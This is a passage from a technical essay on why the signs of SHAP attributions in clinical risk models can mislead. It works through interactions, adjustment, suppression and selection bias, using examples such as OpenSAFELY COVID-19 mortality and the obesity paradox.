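One reply is that the sign does track the response of an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each predictor. With marginal removal, predictor i then has the attribution

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(X_i)\bigr]$$

where g_i is its curve and the last term is the curve's average over the background. A negative value means that replacing the patient's own value with background values would raise the output by that amount on average. This holds whatever the patient's other predictors are. In a model with interactions, the attribution mixes responses from many coalitions, and its sign can be the opposite of what happens when the predictor changes in the patient's own record.

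*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* proves that SHAP with marginal removal recovers the curves of any additive model. With conditional removal, the proof also requires independent predictors. *InstaSHAP* proves that SHAP can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if no model in the class has interactions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) had already argued that Shapley values suit additive models but reveal little about what happens when the inputs of other models change.

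The potassium models are also additive, since each has only one curve, so the reply needs a qualification. A reader can tell model A from model B by comparing many patients' attributions, though not from a single one. Between potassium levels of 4 and 5, the attribution rises from −12 to −8 points in model A and falls from −8 to −12 in model B. A dependence plot, which shows each patient's attribution against the predictor's value, would show these opposite slopes. Yet 81.8% of the biomedical papers that Kim and colleagues examined had no dependence plot, while 84.8% had a SHAP summary plot.

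Logistic regression is the safest case because each predictor's curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale. Li and colleagues chose logistic regression for their coronary calcium model, so readers can tell each predictor's direction from the sign of its coefficient. The paper still needs its causal disclaimer, because a coefficient can describe the model perfectly and have no causal meaning.

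*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual inputs fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of inputs instead.

### Attributions for inputs that make no difference

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to Shapley values on different grounds. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees a classifier's prediction. A set is minimal if removing any input would break that guarantee. They show that Shapley values, even when calculated exactly, can give an irrelevant input more importance than a relevant one.

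A small example shows how an irrelevant input can get credit. Suppose a rule flags every patient as high risk except vaccinated patients with normal blood oxygen, and all four combinations of vaccination status and oxygen level are equally common. A vaccinated patient with low oxygen is flagged. Low oxygen alone guarantees this, so vaccination is irrelevant to the result in the sense that changing it in the patient's record would make no difference.

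The Shapley calculation still gives vaccination a negative attribution. When neither input is known, the average output is 0.75. Learning first that the patient is vaccinated lowers it to 0.5, a change of −0.25. If low oxygen is already known, learning about vaccination doesn't change the output. Vaccination's attribution is the average of these two changes, −0.125, and low oxygen's is +0.375.

The original argument relied on a computer search through every possible function of a few inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that such a search does not scale to more inputs. It proves that misleading cases exist but does not show how common they are in clinical models. A defender of SHAP can correctly answer that −0.125 is an accurate average over coalitions and was never meant to identify which inputs guarantee a prediction. But anyone who accepts this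 defense must give up the interpretation clinicians are most likely to make, that vaccination lowered this patient's predicted risk.

An analyst can find out how a model responds to a change in a predictor without using SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For a yes-or-no predictor, the analyst can switch the value in the patient's record and compare the two predictions. For potassium, the analyst can try several plausible levels and plot the predictions. The altered records should still describe patients who could exist.

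### From the model to real patients

A model's predictions can vary with a predictor in a way that actual risk does not. The model may have overfitted or learned a quirk of how records are kept, such as doctors failing to write down a minor diagnosis in very sick patients. The relationship between the predictor and risk is more credible if it recurs at other hospitals, if predicted and actual risks match in patients with and without the predictor, and if examining patients directly confirms their records.

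Wang and colleagues simulated datasets in which they knew the true direction and relative strength of every predictor, to test how well explanations recover these patterns. SHAP and LIME explanations often looked right on average. Good explanations required a highly accurate model, but some were far from the truth even when the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between predictors was the main source of error, and other kinds of complexity had little effect.

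They also found that when models with similar accuracy gave different explanations, those explanations were less likely to match the truth, especially about relative strength. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative about whether the explanations were correct. A researcher who wants to report a negative predictor can therefore fit several good models and check whether its direction is the same in all of them. Agreement on direction cannot rule out an error in the records, because all the models learn from the same records.

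This kind of disagreement cannot always be resolved for rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated predictors can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one good model depends more on creatinine and an equally good one depends more on urea. A complete ranking must put one predictor above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them. The proof concerns only order and does not show whether the models agree on a predictor's sign.

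### From association to treatment

A pattern in real patients may still have a non-causal explanation, as with the useless drug. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when changing a model's input does reveal a cause. They switch a yes-or-no predictor from 0 to 1, keep the patient's other predictors as they are, and average the change in predicted risk over all patients:

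$$\text{AMIE}(X_i) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y \mid X_i = 1, \mathbf{x}') - P(y \mid X_i = 0, \mathbf{x}')\bigr]$$

Here y is the outcome and **x**′ holds the other predictors. Under four conditions, this average is nonzero if and only if the predictor is a direct cause of the outcome:

- The data contain every relevant variable.
- No predictor is a consequence of the outcome.
- The statistical dependencies in the data match the causal diagram.
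- The model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly.

Clinical datasets rarely meet these conditions. Frailty, for example, affects survival but often goes unrecorded. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a causal interpretation is impossible if a direct cause is missing and no recorded variable stands in for it. Some models also use consequences of the outcome as predictors. The highest-ranked predictor of heart damage in Zhang and Zhang's study was AST, an enzyme that, as they explain, leaks from injured heart muscle. In the dementia study, some participants already had dementia, so the disease may have altered their proteins.

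Even under ideal conditions, the theorem identifies only direct causes. If a vaccine worked entirely by raising antibody levels and the model included those levels, changing only the vaccination input would not change the predicted risk, even though the vaccine is protective. Evidence for a causal effect must come from a randomized trial, or from an observational study that measures the likely confounders and states its causal assumptions.

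The last premise concerns how doctors would intervene. Suppose low sodium did contribute to heart damage in children with pneumonia. Doctors could raise it by restricting fluids or by giving concentrated saline, and these treatments affect the circulation differently. One might help while the other did harm, even if both raised sodium to the same level. To test Zhang and Zhang's recommendation, researchers would have to randomly assign children to a particular way of correcting sodium and compare how many developed heart damage.

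Vaccine trials provide this kind of evidence because they assign the same treatment that doctors will later give. Their results still depend on the dose, the participants and the circulating strain, so a vaccine that protected 70-year-olds one winter may protect them less the next.

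## Interaction and adjustment

The sign of a predictor can depend on what else is in the model. One reason is interaction. If the model responds to hypertension differently in young and old patients, a young patient's attribution for hypertension will partly reflect the response in old patients. Adjustment can also change the sign, even without interaction. Adding lung disease to a model can turn the coefficient for smoking from positive to negative, because the coefficient then measures the association between smoking and the outcome among patients with the same lung disease status.

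### A young patient with hypertension

Suppose a model predicts the log-odds of death from two yes-or-no predictors, old age (a) and hypertension, or high blood pressure (h):

$$f(a,h) = b_0 + b_a\,a + b_h\,h + g\,a\,h$$

The last term is the interaction, so hypertension changes the output by b_h in a young patient and by b_h + g in an old one. The proportion of background patients who are old is p_a, and the proportion with hypertension is p_h. If the two predictors are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same result.

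Hypertension's attribution is the average of what it adds when age is unknown and what it adds when age is known. If age is unknown, the algorithm uses the ages of the background patients, so hypertension adds (h − p_h)(b_h + g p_a). If age is known, it adds (h − p_h)(b_h + g a). The average is

$$\phi_h = (h-p_h)\left[b_h + g\,\frac{a+p_a}{2}\right]$$

Suppose b_h = 0.4 and g = −0.9, with 95% of background patients old and 30% hypertensive. For a young patient with hypertension, the two amounts are 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.855) = −0.32 and 0.7 × 0.4 = +0.28, so the attribution is −0.02. But hypertension raises that patient's log-odds by 0.4 in this model, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.5.

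The negative sign follows correctly from the formula, which computes half of the interaction using the patient's own age and half using the ages of the background patients, nearly all of whom are old.

| Patient | Effect of hypertension on the log-odds | Attribution with hypertension | Attribution without hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | +0.4 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Old | −0.5 | −0.33 | +0.14 |

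In a beeswarm plot, every patient with hypertension would be to the left of zero and every patient without it to the right. Hypertension would look like a negative predictor at all ages, although it raises the model's predicted risk in young patients.

The young patient's attribution would be positive if fewer than 89% of background patients were old, and it would be +0.28 if all of them were young. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) gives a similar example, in which the output rises or falls by 3 for each unit of one predictor, depending on the value of another. SHAP values calculated over the whole population have slopes of only 1.5 and −1.5. Recalculating them within each subgroup brings the slopes close to the true ones, but the analyst has to find the right subgroups first.

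Removing the interaction from the model would not help. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) notes that an attribution in a linear model does not depend on the other predictors' values. However, a logistic regression without the product term would use one coefficient for everyone. With 95% of patients old, that coefficient would be close to −0.5, and the young patient's attribution would be about −0.3, further from the response in the original model.

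### SHAP interaction values

An analyst can separate the interaction from the rest of the attribution. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, define the SHAP interaction value of predictors i and j as

$$\Phi_{i,j} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{T} w_T\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\bigr]$$

$$w_T = \frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-2)!}{(M-1)!}$$

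Here M is the number of predictors, and the sum covers every coalition T that contains neither i nor j. The term in brackets is the change from adding both predictors to T minus the sum of the changes from adding each one alone. The weights w_T add up to 1, and the factor of one half splits the average difference equally between the two predictors. A predictor's main effect is its ordinary SHAP value minus the sum of its interaction values.

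For the young patient with hypertension, the interaction with age totals +0.60, split equally between the two predictors. Hypertension's attribution is −0.02, so its main effect is −0.02 − 0.30 = −0.32. The attribution is close to zero because the main effect and the interaction share are both large and nearly cancel.

The name "main effect" can mislead, however, because −0.32 is what hypertension adds on average over the background ages. It is even further from the young patient's response than the original attribution. Adding both halves of the interaction gives +0.28, what hypertension adds when the patient's age is known. This has the right sign but is smaller than 0.4 because the comparison is with background patients, 30% of whom also have hypertension.

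*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) extends this to interactions of any size. With marginal removal, a predictor's SHAP value is its own component plus half of each two-way interaction involving that predictor, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. Pairwise interaction values therefore cannot fully separate the parts of a model that has three-way interactions.

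Hiabu and colleagues give the example of the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both predictors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the first predictor's own component is +0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. Yet if x₂ stays at −0.7, the output falls by 0.4 for every unit that x₁ rises. Such cancellation also lowers a predictor's mean absolute SHAP value, so they suggest ranking predictors by the absolute size of each component instead.

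There is some evidence that people find the equal split fair. Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 people a small model in which having both a fever and a cough raised a disease risk score from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the SHAP values. But the study did not test whether participants could tell from an attribution how the score would change if one symptom changed.

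In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) modelled deaths over 20 years among 14,407 Americans. A systolic blood pressure of 180 received a larger attribution in younger people than in older ones. In a dependence plot this appears as vertical spread among people with the same blood pressure, and plotting the interaction with age separately shows where the spread comes from. The interaction between age and sex was harder to see in ordinary SHAP values because being male raised the predicted risk at every age. The interaction values showed that the gap between men and women was largest at about 60.

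Nishino and colleagues used interaction values in their models of surgical complications. The length of the operation interacted prominently with fluid balance, albumin and age, among other predictors. Their summary averages the absolute interaction values, so it shows which predictors interact but not whether a long operation adds more to the predicted risk of an older patient or a younger one.

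### Interactions created by the scale

A model with no interactions in log-odds can still have them in probability. In the earlier example with heart failure and male sex, heart failure added 5.9 percentage points to a woman's risk and 12.0 points to a man's, although the model had no product term.

For a man with heart failure, the SHAP interaction value is zero in log-odds but 1.4 percentage points for each predictor on the probability scale. An interaction plot in percentage points can therefore show interactions even when the model has no interaction terms. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of randomized trials, addresses the related mistake of treating the coefficient of a product term in a nonlinear model as a complete measure of how an effect differs between groups.

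This kind of interaction changes the size of a yes-or-no predictor's attribution but cannot reverse its sign. If heart failure raises the log-odds by 2.0 in everyone, it also raises everyone's probability, so an average of those increases must be positive. The reversal in the young patient with hypertension required a model whose response to hypertension changes direction with age.

### The Table 2 fallacy

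Many medical papers describe the participants in Table 1 and list an adjusted ratio for every predictor in Table 2, usually from a single regression. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) warn that this format encourages readers to interpret all the ratios the same way, although different ratios may correspond to different causal questions.

"The Table 2 Fallacy" gives the example of a study of whether HIV infection causes strokes. In its diagram, age affects smoking, HIV infection and stroke; smoking affects HIV infection and stroke; and HIV infection affects stroke. A regression with all three predictors adjusts for age and smoking, the two confounders of HIV's effect, so the HIV coefficient measures the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of stroke. The smoking coefficient excludes any harm that smoking does by making HIV infection more likely. The age coefficient excludes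 any effect that age has through smoking or HIV infection. The three coefficients can all be correct, but they are not comparable because they measure different kinds of effect.

If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still valid because the model adjusts for smoking. But the smoking coefficient is confounded, and the age coefficient is biased too, because smoking is a collider between age and the unmeasured factor. A model can therefore be adequate for one predictor and inadequate for the others. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that more careful fitting cannot solve this because a single regression must make the same adjustments for every variable.

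Chronic lung disease can reverse the sign for smoking in this way. Suppose that half of a population smokes, and that 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have chronic lung disease. A model with both predictors correctly gives these risks of death:

| | Healthy lungs | Chronic lung disease | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 4% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Smokers | 3% | 19% | 7.8% |

With lung disease held fixed, smoking lowers the predicted risk by 1 percentage point. But if smoking causes the extra lung disease and there is no confounding, it raises the risk by 3 points in total. It raises the risk by 4 points by causing lung disease in another 25% of smokers, each of whom gains 16 points of risk, and lowers it by 1 point through other routes.

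With marginal removal, every smoker gets an attribution of −0.5 points for smoking and every non-smoker gets +0.5. A patient with lung disease gets +13.2 points for the disease, which includes the harm smoking does through the lungs. The explanation is accurate, and the model has no interaction. But a reader who concluded that smoking was protective would be confusing the effect of smoking at a fixed level of lung disease with the effect of taking up smoking.

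Conditional removal would give smokers a positive attribution, +0.5 points with healthy lungs and +0.7 with lung disease, because lung disease is more common among smokers. The sign happens to match that of the total effect. But the attributions would be the same if smoking did not cause lung disease and the two occurred together because of a common cause, so we cannot tell from the attributions which explanation is right.

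A SHAP summary plot has the same problem as Table 2 because it lists every predictor from one model side by side. *Reflection on modern methods*, which compares models for prediction with models for intervention, notes that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. In the HIV example, Westreich and Greenland would estimate the total effect of smoking from a model that adjusts for age but not HIV, and the total effect of age from a model with age alone. They also suggest reporting only the main exposure in the table and moving the adjustment variables to a footnote.

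None of this is a reason to remove lung disease from a risk model. Without it, the model in the example would predict 7.8% for all smokers, which is too high for those with healthy lungs and far too low for those with lung disease.

The fallacy also applies to interactions. A product term may show that the association between HIV and stroke is stronger in smokers, but an unmeasured factor that is more common among smokers could be responsible. Westreich and Greenland explain that, in that case, giving up smoking might not change the effect of HIV at all. SHAP interaction values separate interactions from main effects, but this separation cannot rule out such a factor.

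### Smoking and hypertension in OpenSAFELY

A study of COVID-19 deaths in England shows that both adjustment and interaction can reverse the sign of an association. Researchers used OpenSAFELY, a secure platform for analysing health records, to study 17,278,392 adults, of whom 10,926 died with COVID-19 between February and early May 2020.

The study used a Cox regression, not SHAP. A Cox regression models the hazard, which here is the death rate among people still alive, and gives hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.14 means a death rate 14% higher than in the comparison group. The full model included age, sex, obesity, smoking, deprivation, blood pressure and many diseases. For smoking, the model compared current smokers with people who had never smoked. The hypertension group included people who had a diagnosis or whose latest blood pressure reading was high.

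| Adjustment | Current smoking (95% interval) | Hypertension (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 1.14 (1.05–1.23) | 1.09 (1.05–1.14) |
| Age, sex and chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 (0.90–1.06) | not reported |
| Age, sex, diabetes and obesity | not reported | 0.97 (0.92–1.01) |
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 (0.98–1.18) | not reported |
| Full model | 0.89 (0.82–0.97) | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) |

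Both ratios moved from above 1 to below 1, and neither change required an interaction. The change in the smoking ratio would also reverse the sign of smoking's attribution. A Cox regression is linear in the logarithm of the hazard, so the shortcut for linear models applies. With 17% of adults smoking, a smoker's attribution for current smoking would be about +0.11 in the age-sex model and −0.10 in the full model.

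To find the reason, the researchers added other predictors to the age-sex model one at a time. Chronic respiratory disease accounted for most of the change in the smoking ratio. They noted that this and other diseases could be consequences of smoking, so the full model's ratio has no causal interpretation. The ratio was 1.07 with demographic adjustment only. They concluded that the data did not support a protective effect of nicotine, and that any increase in risk from current smoking was likely to be small.

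Adjusting for diabetes and obesity accounted for most of the change in the estimate for hypertension, and this adjustment may have been partly appropriate. Obesity can cause hypertension and may worsen COVID-19, which would make it a confounder. But the full model also includes heart disease, kidney disease and stroke, which hypertension can cause, so neither 1.09 nor 0.89 is a clear estimate of hypertension's total effect.

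The researchers had to defend the study against causal readings from the start. Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020) wrote an open letter, *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*, objecting to the first version's statement that current smokers showed "a slight protective effect" and to a claim on Twitter that smoking was protective. They also asked what use a single ratio from such a large model would be, even for prediction. In the *Peer Review File*, a journal referee asked whether some models were "overadjusted". The researchers replied that they wanted to describe associations and had added the checks on smoking and hypertension to explain why some associations ran in unexpected directions.

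*Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)* agrees that readers should avoid causal interpretations, and says the ambiguous phrase "risk factors" has been dropped. It defends descriptive studies as a way to build knowledge about a new disease and choose questions for causal research. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the table, but *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* considers the coefficients of adjustment variables not worth reporting in causal studies.

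### The reversal with age

The researchers also tested whether the association between hypertension and death varied with age, and found strong evidence that it did. A later *Post-publications supplement* repeated this for the other predictors, adding one interaction with age at a time to the full model. It gives these hazard ratios:

| Age | Current smoking | Hypertension, supplement | Hypertension, original paper |
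|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 0.29 | 2.39 | 3.10 |
| 40–49 | 0.48 | 2.31 | 2.73 |
| 50–59 | 0.73 | 1.80 | 2.07 |
| 60–69 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| 70–79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 80 and over | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The two sets of hypertension ratios differ, but both fall below 1 at about age 70. This reversal is an interaction because it occurs between patients within the same model. The overall ratio of 0.89 mostly reflects older people, because 83% of those who died were aged 70 or over. Among people under 70, the hypertension ratio in the supplement is 1.87 with adjustment for age and sex and 1.21 with full adjustment, so the further adjustment weakened the association but did not reverse it.

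SHAP would average over age differently, because it weights by background patients rather than by deaths. Only 18% of the adults in the study were 70 or over. If an analyst explained the supplement's hypertension model using all 17 million adults as the background, and age and hypertension were independent, a version of the earlier formula with six age groups would give hypertension an attribution of about +0.09 on the log-hazard scale for an 80-year-old who has it. Yet the model's hazard for that person is 22% lower than it would be without hypertension. The reverse happened in the first example, where the young patient's attribution was negative because most of the background was old.

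An average over all ages can also be a poor basis for policy. *Choice of Outcome in COVID-19 Studies and Implications for Policy* (Westreich, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) reports that in August 2020 the French government, citing only the OpenSAFELY study, removed hypertension, chronic respiratory disease and chronic cardiovascular disease from its definition of people vulnerable to COVID-19. A French court later overturned the decision. For people in their forties, the supplement's ratio for hypertension was 2.31.

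They also object that the study's outcome combines the risk of catching the virus with the risk of dying once infected. If people with lung disease were half as likely to be infected because they stayed at home, but four times as likely to die if infected, their overall death rate would be only twice as high. Relying on that ratio to decide to remove their protection would underestimate the danger to them.

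### What remains unexplained

According to the original study, the reasons for the low hypertension ratio in older people were unclear, and it recommended further research on frailty, other diseases and medication. Frailty could produce this pattern if it lowered some people's blood pressure and made them more likely to die, because the group without hypertension would then include more frail people. In that case, the interaction with age would not mean that hypertension becomes beneficial as people age.

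People with hypertension may also have taken more care to avoid infection. When the researchers counted only deaths up to 6 April 2020, before social distancing rules should have affected mortality, the fully adjusted ratio for hypertension was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). This is closer to 1 than the main result, as expected if people with hypertension became more careful later, but the intervals overlap, so the evidence is weak.

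The smoking result is harder to explain by adjustment than the study's first checks suggested. Among people under 70, the supplement gives a ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.74 to 1.00) for current smoking after adjustment for age and sex alone. Full adjustment lowers the ratio to 0.62, but the age-and-sex model does not include lung disease, so holding lung disease fixed cannot explain why its ratio is below 1. Differences in exposure to the virus, unmeasured confounders or errors in smoking records might explain it, but the supplement does not test these possibilities.

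## Suppression and selection

Holding a collider fixed can make its causes look related when they are not, which can give a harmless or harmful predictor a negative attribution. In suppression, the collider is another predictor in the model. In selection, the collider is inclusion in the dataset, which is fixed because the data contain only people who were included.

### A large breakfast before a glucose test

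Martin and Haufe give a simple example of suppression in *cc-Shapley*. Patients take a blood glucose test for diabetes, but they ignore the instruction not to eat beforehand. In the simulation, the glucose reading is

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrate} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

Carbohydrate is the number of grams eaten at breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate and diabetes are independent, so knowing only a patient's carbohydrate intake does not help predict whether they have diabetes.

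The best model first corrects the reading for breakfast. Let r be the glucose reading minus 0.4 times the carbohydrate. Its average is 85 in patients without diabetes and 125 in patients with it. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of diabetes are the log-odds before the test, ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73, plus a term for how much better r fits a patient with diabetes than one without:

$$\text{log-odds} = -1.73 + \frac{(r-85)^2-(r-125)^2}{2 \times 10^2} \approx 0.4\,(\text{glucose} - 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrate} - 109)$$

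Multiplying out the brackets gives carbohydrate a coefficient of −0.16 per gram. At a glucose reading of 130, the model predicts a 57% chance of diabetes for a patient who ate 50 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast and a 5% chance for one who ate 70 grams. The larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose, so the same reading is weaker evidence of diabetes.

Carbohydrate belongs in the model because it raises the AUC from 0.977, with glucose alone, to 0.998. Breakfast causes half of the variation in glucose among patients with the same diabetes status. Adjusting for carbohydrate removes that variation, which doubles the coefficient of glucose from 0.2 to 0.4. Carbohydrate is called a suppressor because it removes irrelevant variation from another predictor.

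The carbohydrate coefficient of −0.16 does not mean that carbohydrate is protective. If a patient ate another 10 grams, the glucose reading would rise by 4 on average. The extra carbohydrate would lower the log-odds by 1.6 and the higher glucose would raise them by 1.6, so the prediction would stay the same. The coefficient is the change in log-odds for each additional gram recorded while glucose stays fixed, as could happen if a patient misremembered what they ate at breakfast.

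### Does Kernel SHAP credit suppressors?

Kernel SHAP with marginal removal gives carbohydrate an attribution of −0.16 × (carbohydrate − 60) on the log-odds scale. The attribution is −6.4 for a patient who ate 100 grams and +6.4 for one who ate 20 grams. In a ranking by mean absolute SHAP value, carbohydrate would score about half as high as glucose, despite being unrelated to diabetes.

Conditional removal does not solve the problem. For the patient with a glucose reading of 130 and a 70-gram breakfast, now using the probability scale, conditioning on the breakfast first leaves the average prediction at 15%. If glucose is already known, conditioning on the breakfast lowers the prediction from 18% to 5%. Carbohydrate's attribution is the average of these two changes, about −6 percentage points.

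Haufe and colleagues had already shown in 2014 that the weights of an ordinary linear model can highlight suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what several popular explanation methods do in a similar case. One predictor, x₁, contains the signal to be detected plus noise. The other, x₂, contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in x₁. With marginal removal, the SHAP values are

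$$\phi_1 = \alpha x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}\, x_2$$

where c is the correlation between the two noises, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and α is a positive constant. Unless c is zero, the suppressor gets credit. In one of their illustrations, c is 0.8 and the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the two weights almost equal in size. In other cases the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative predictor, so looking only at the top of a ranking does not help.

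LIME, partial dependence plots and importance scores based on shuffling also assigned importance to the suppressor. One Shapley method gave it exactly zero by dividing up a measure of the model's fit (R²) instead of a prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) therefore notes that the result for Shapley values may depend on the value function. Martin and Haufe reply that the zero result holds only for that example and under a particular approximation.

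Whether this is a fault depends on what the attribution is for. Wilming and colleagues count a predictor as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and Kernel SHAP does not meet that criterion. The argument for marginal removal holds that an attribution should describe the model, and this model does depend on the carbohydrate entry. If a patient under-reported breakfast by 20 grams, the log-odds would be 3.2 too high, and an auditor would want to know that. Neither view supports calling breakfast protective.

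### When a harmful factor is the suppressor

Breakfast has no effect on diabetes in the first example, but suppression can also reverse the sign of a real cause's attribution. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, each extra point of BMI raises the log-odds of diabetes by 0.1. The model predicts diabetes from BMI, blood glucose and average blood sugar. Diabetes raises both blood readings, but so does a high BMI, even in people without diabetes.

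Both readings are therefore colliders. For a patient with given readings, a higher BMI explains more of the raised sugar, so diabetes is less likely. Under the simulation's equations, raising BMI by one point near 25 lowers the log-odds of diabetes by about 5.7 when both readings stay fixed. The Shapley value averages BMI's contribution over coalitions with and without the readings. BMI raises the prediction when it is the only known predictor, but it lowers the prediction enough in other coalitions that high BMI gets negative attributions overall.

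Martin and Haufe designed this example by hand, with extreme numbers. Diabetes raises average blood sugar by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, so the blood tests alone are almost enough to make the diagnosis. The example proves that a reversal can happen, but not that it is common. Martin and Haufe also found a milder case in a model fitted to real protein measurements, where the protein PKC had a slightly positive association with the target protein but mixed or even negative Shapley values.

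This problem arises most naturally when a model predicts a cause from its effects, as diagnostic models do when they infer a disease from symptoms and blood tests. Zhang and Zhang's model of heart damage partly does this, because its top predictor, AST, is a result of the damage.

If a predictor's association with the outcome disappears or reverses when the analyst considers it alone, this may indicate suppression. But adjusting for a confounder or a mediator can also reverse an association, so the analyst needs to know which variables cause which to identify suppression. The correction that Martin and Haufe propose also requires a causal diagram.

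### How admission can create a protective factor

In selection, the collider does not have to be one of the predictors. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, half have factor S and 10% have disease D. The two are independent, so S neither causes nor prevents D. A hospital admits 80% of people with D, whether or not they have S. It admits 20% of people with S alone and 5% of people with neither.

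| | With S | Without S |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People with D | 500 | 500 |
| Admitted with D | 400 | 400 |
| Admitted without D | 900 | 225 |
| Share of admitted patients who have D | 31% | 64% |

In the population, the odds ratio between S and D is 1. Among admitted patients it is (400 × 225)/(900 × 400) = 0.25, as if S prevented most cases of D. This happens because S can lead to hospital admission. Patients without S were usually admitted for another reason, and for most of them that reason was D.

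The size of the distortion depends only on the four admission probabilities:

$$\text{odds ratio in the sample} = \text{true odds ratio} \times \frac{p_{SD}\; p_{0}}{p_{S}\; p_{D}}$$

Here p_SD is the probability of admission with both S and D, p_S and p_D are the probabilities with S alone and D alone, and p₀ is the probability with neither. If the hospital admitted only 20% of people with D alone, the fraction would be (0.8 × 0.05)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 1, and the bias would disappear because S and D would each multiply the chance of admission by four and together multiply it by sixteen. Selection on two causes therefore does not always create an association, and it can create a positive one if their combined effect is larger than the product of their separate effects.

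A logistic model trained on the admitted patients, with S as its only predictor, would give S a coefficient of −1.39. Since 68% of admitted patients have S, the attribution is −0.45 for a patient with S and +0.94 for a patient without it. The predictions are correct for this hospital, where patients with S have D less often, but they would be wrong for the general population. The sign of the attribution does not show whether S prevents D.

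Neither a more accurate SHAP calculation nor more patients from the same hospital would reveal the problem. Testing the model elsewhere may not reveal it either, because another hospital with similar admission practices would have the same misleading association. With suppression, an analyst can at least refit the model without the collider, but with selection there is no column to remove, because every patient in the data was admitted.

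### The obesity paradox

Obesity increases the risk of heart failure, yet among people who already have heart failure, those with obesity tend to live longer. Researchers call this the obesity paradox and have also reported it in coronary artery disease and type 2 diabetes. A model trained to predict death in such patients could easily give high BMI negative attributions.

Selection is one possible explanation. *Association of body mass index and long-term mortality* describes how it could work among people who have had a heart attack, which both obesity and smoking can cause. Survivors with a high BMI are less likely than other survivors to have other causes, such as smoking. If those causes also raise the risk of death after a heart attack more than obesity does, a high BMI will appear protective.

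Confounding by illness severity is another explanation, and two studies of heart failure tested it by adding predictors in stages. *Anthropometric measures and adverse outcomes in heart failure with reduced ejection fraction* (Butt, Petrie and colleagues, 2023) used data from a drug trial with 8,399 patients whose hearts pumped weakly. *Overweight and obesity association with mortality in patients with heart failure* (Garin, Carballo and colleagues, 2026) followed 957 patients after emergency admission in Geneva. Both studies adjusted last for NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. The table gives hazard ratios for death with 95% intervals.

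| Adjustment | Butt and colleagues: BMI of 35 or more, compared with normal weight | Garin and colleagues: each extra BMI point |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 0.71 (0.58–0.86) | 0.96 (0.94–0.98) |
| Age, sex, other diseases and clinical measures | 0.71 (0.57–0.87) | 0.97 (0.95–1.00) |
| The same, plus NT-proBNP | 0.94 (0.76–1.16) | 1.00 (0.96–1.02) |

Garin and colleagues conclude that differences in age, other diseases and severity can fully explain the paradox. This goes further than the data allow, because NT-proBNP is a collider. Severe heart failure raises it, but obesity lowers it, even in healthy people. If an obese patient and a lean patient have the same NT-proBNP, the obese patient probably has the worse heart failure. This is the breakfast example with the direction reversed, since obesity lowers the reading. Adjusting for NT-proBNP therefore removes some confounding by severity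 but may also make obesity look more harmful than it is, so a ratio of 1.00 could hide a modest benefit.

BMI is also a poor measure of body fat, especially in heart failure, where retained fluid adds weight. Butt and colleagues therefore compared patients by waist-to-height ratio. The fifth of patients with the highest ratios had a hazard ratio for death of 0.82 compared with the lowest fifth, a weaker paradox than with BMI. After full adjustment, the hazard ratio was 1.10 (interval 0.87 to 1.39). That adjustment included BMI, so the result compares patients with different waist-to-height ratios but the same BMI.

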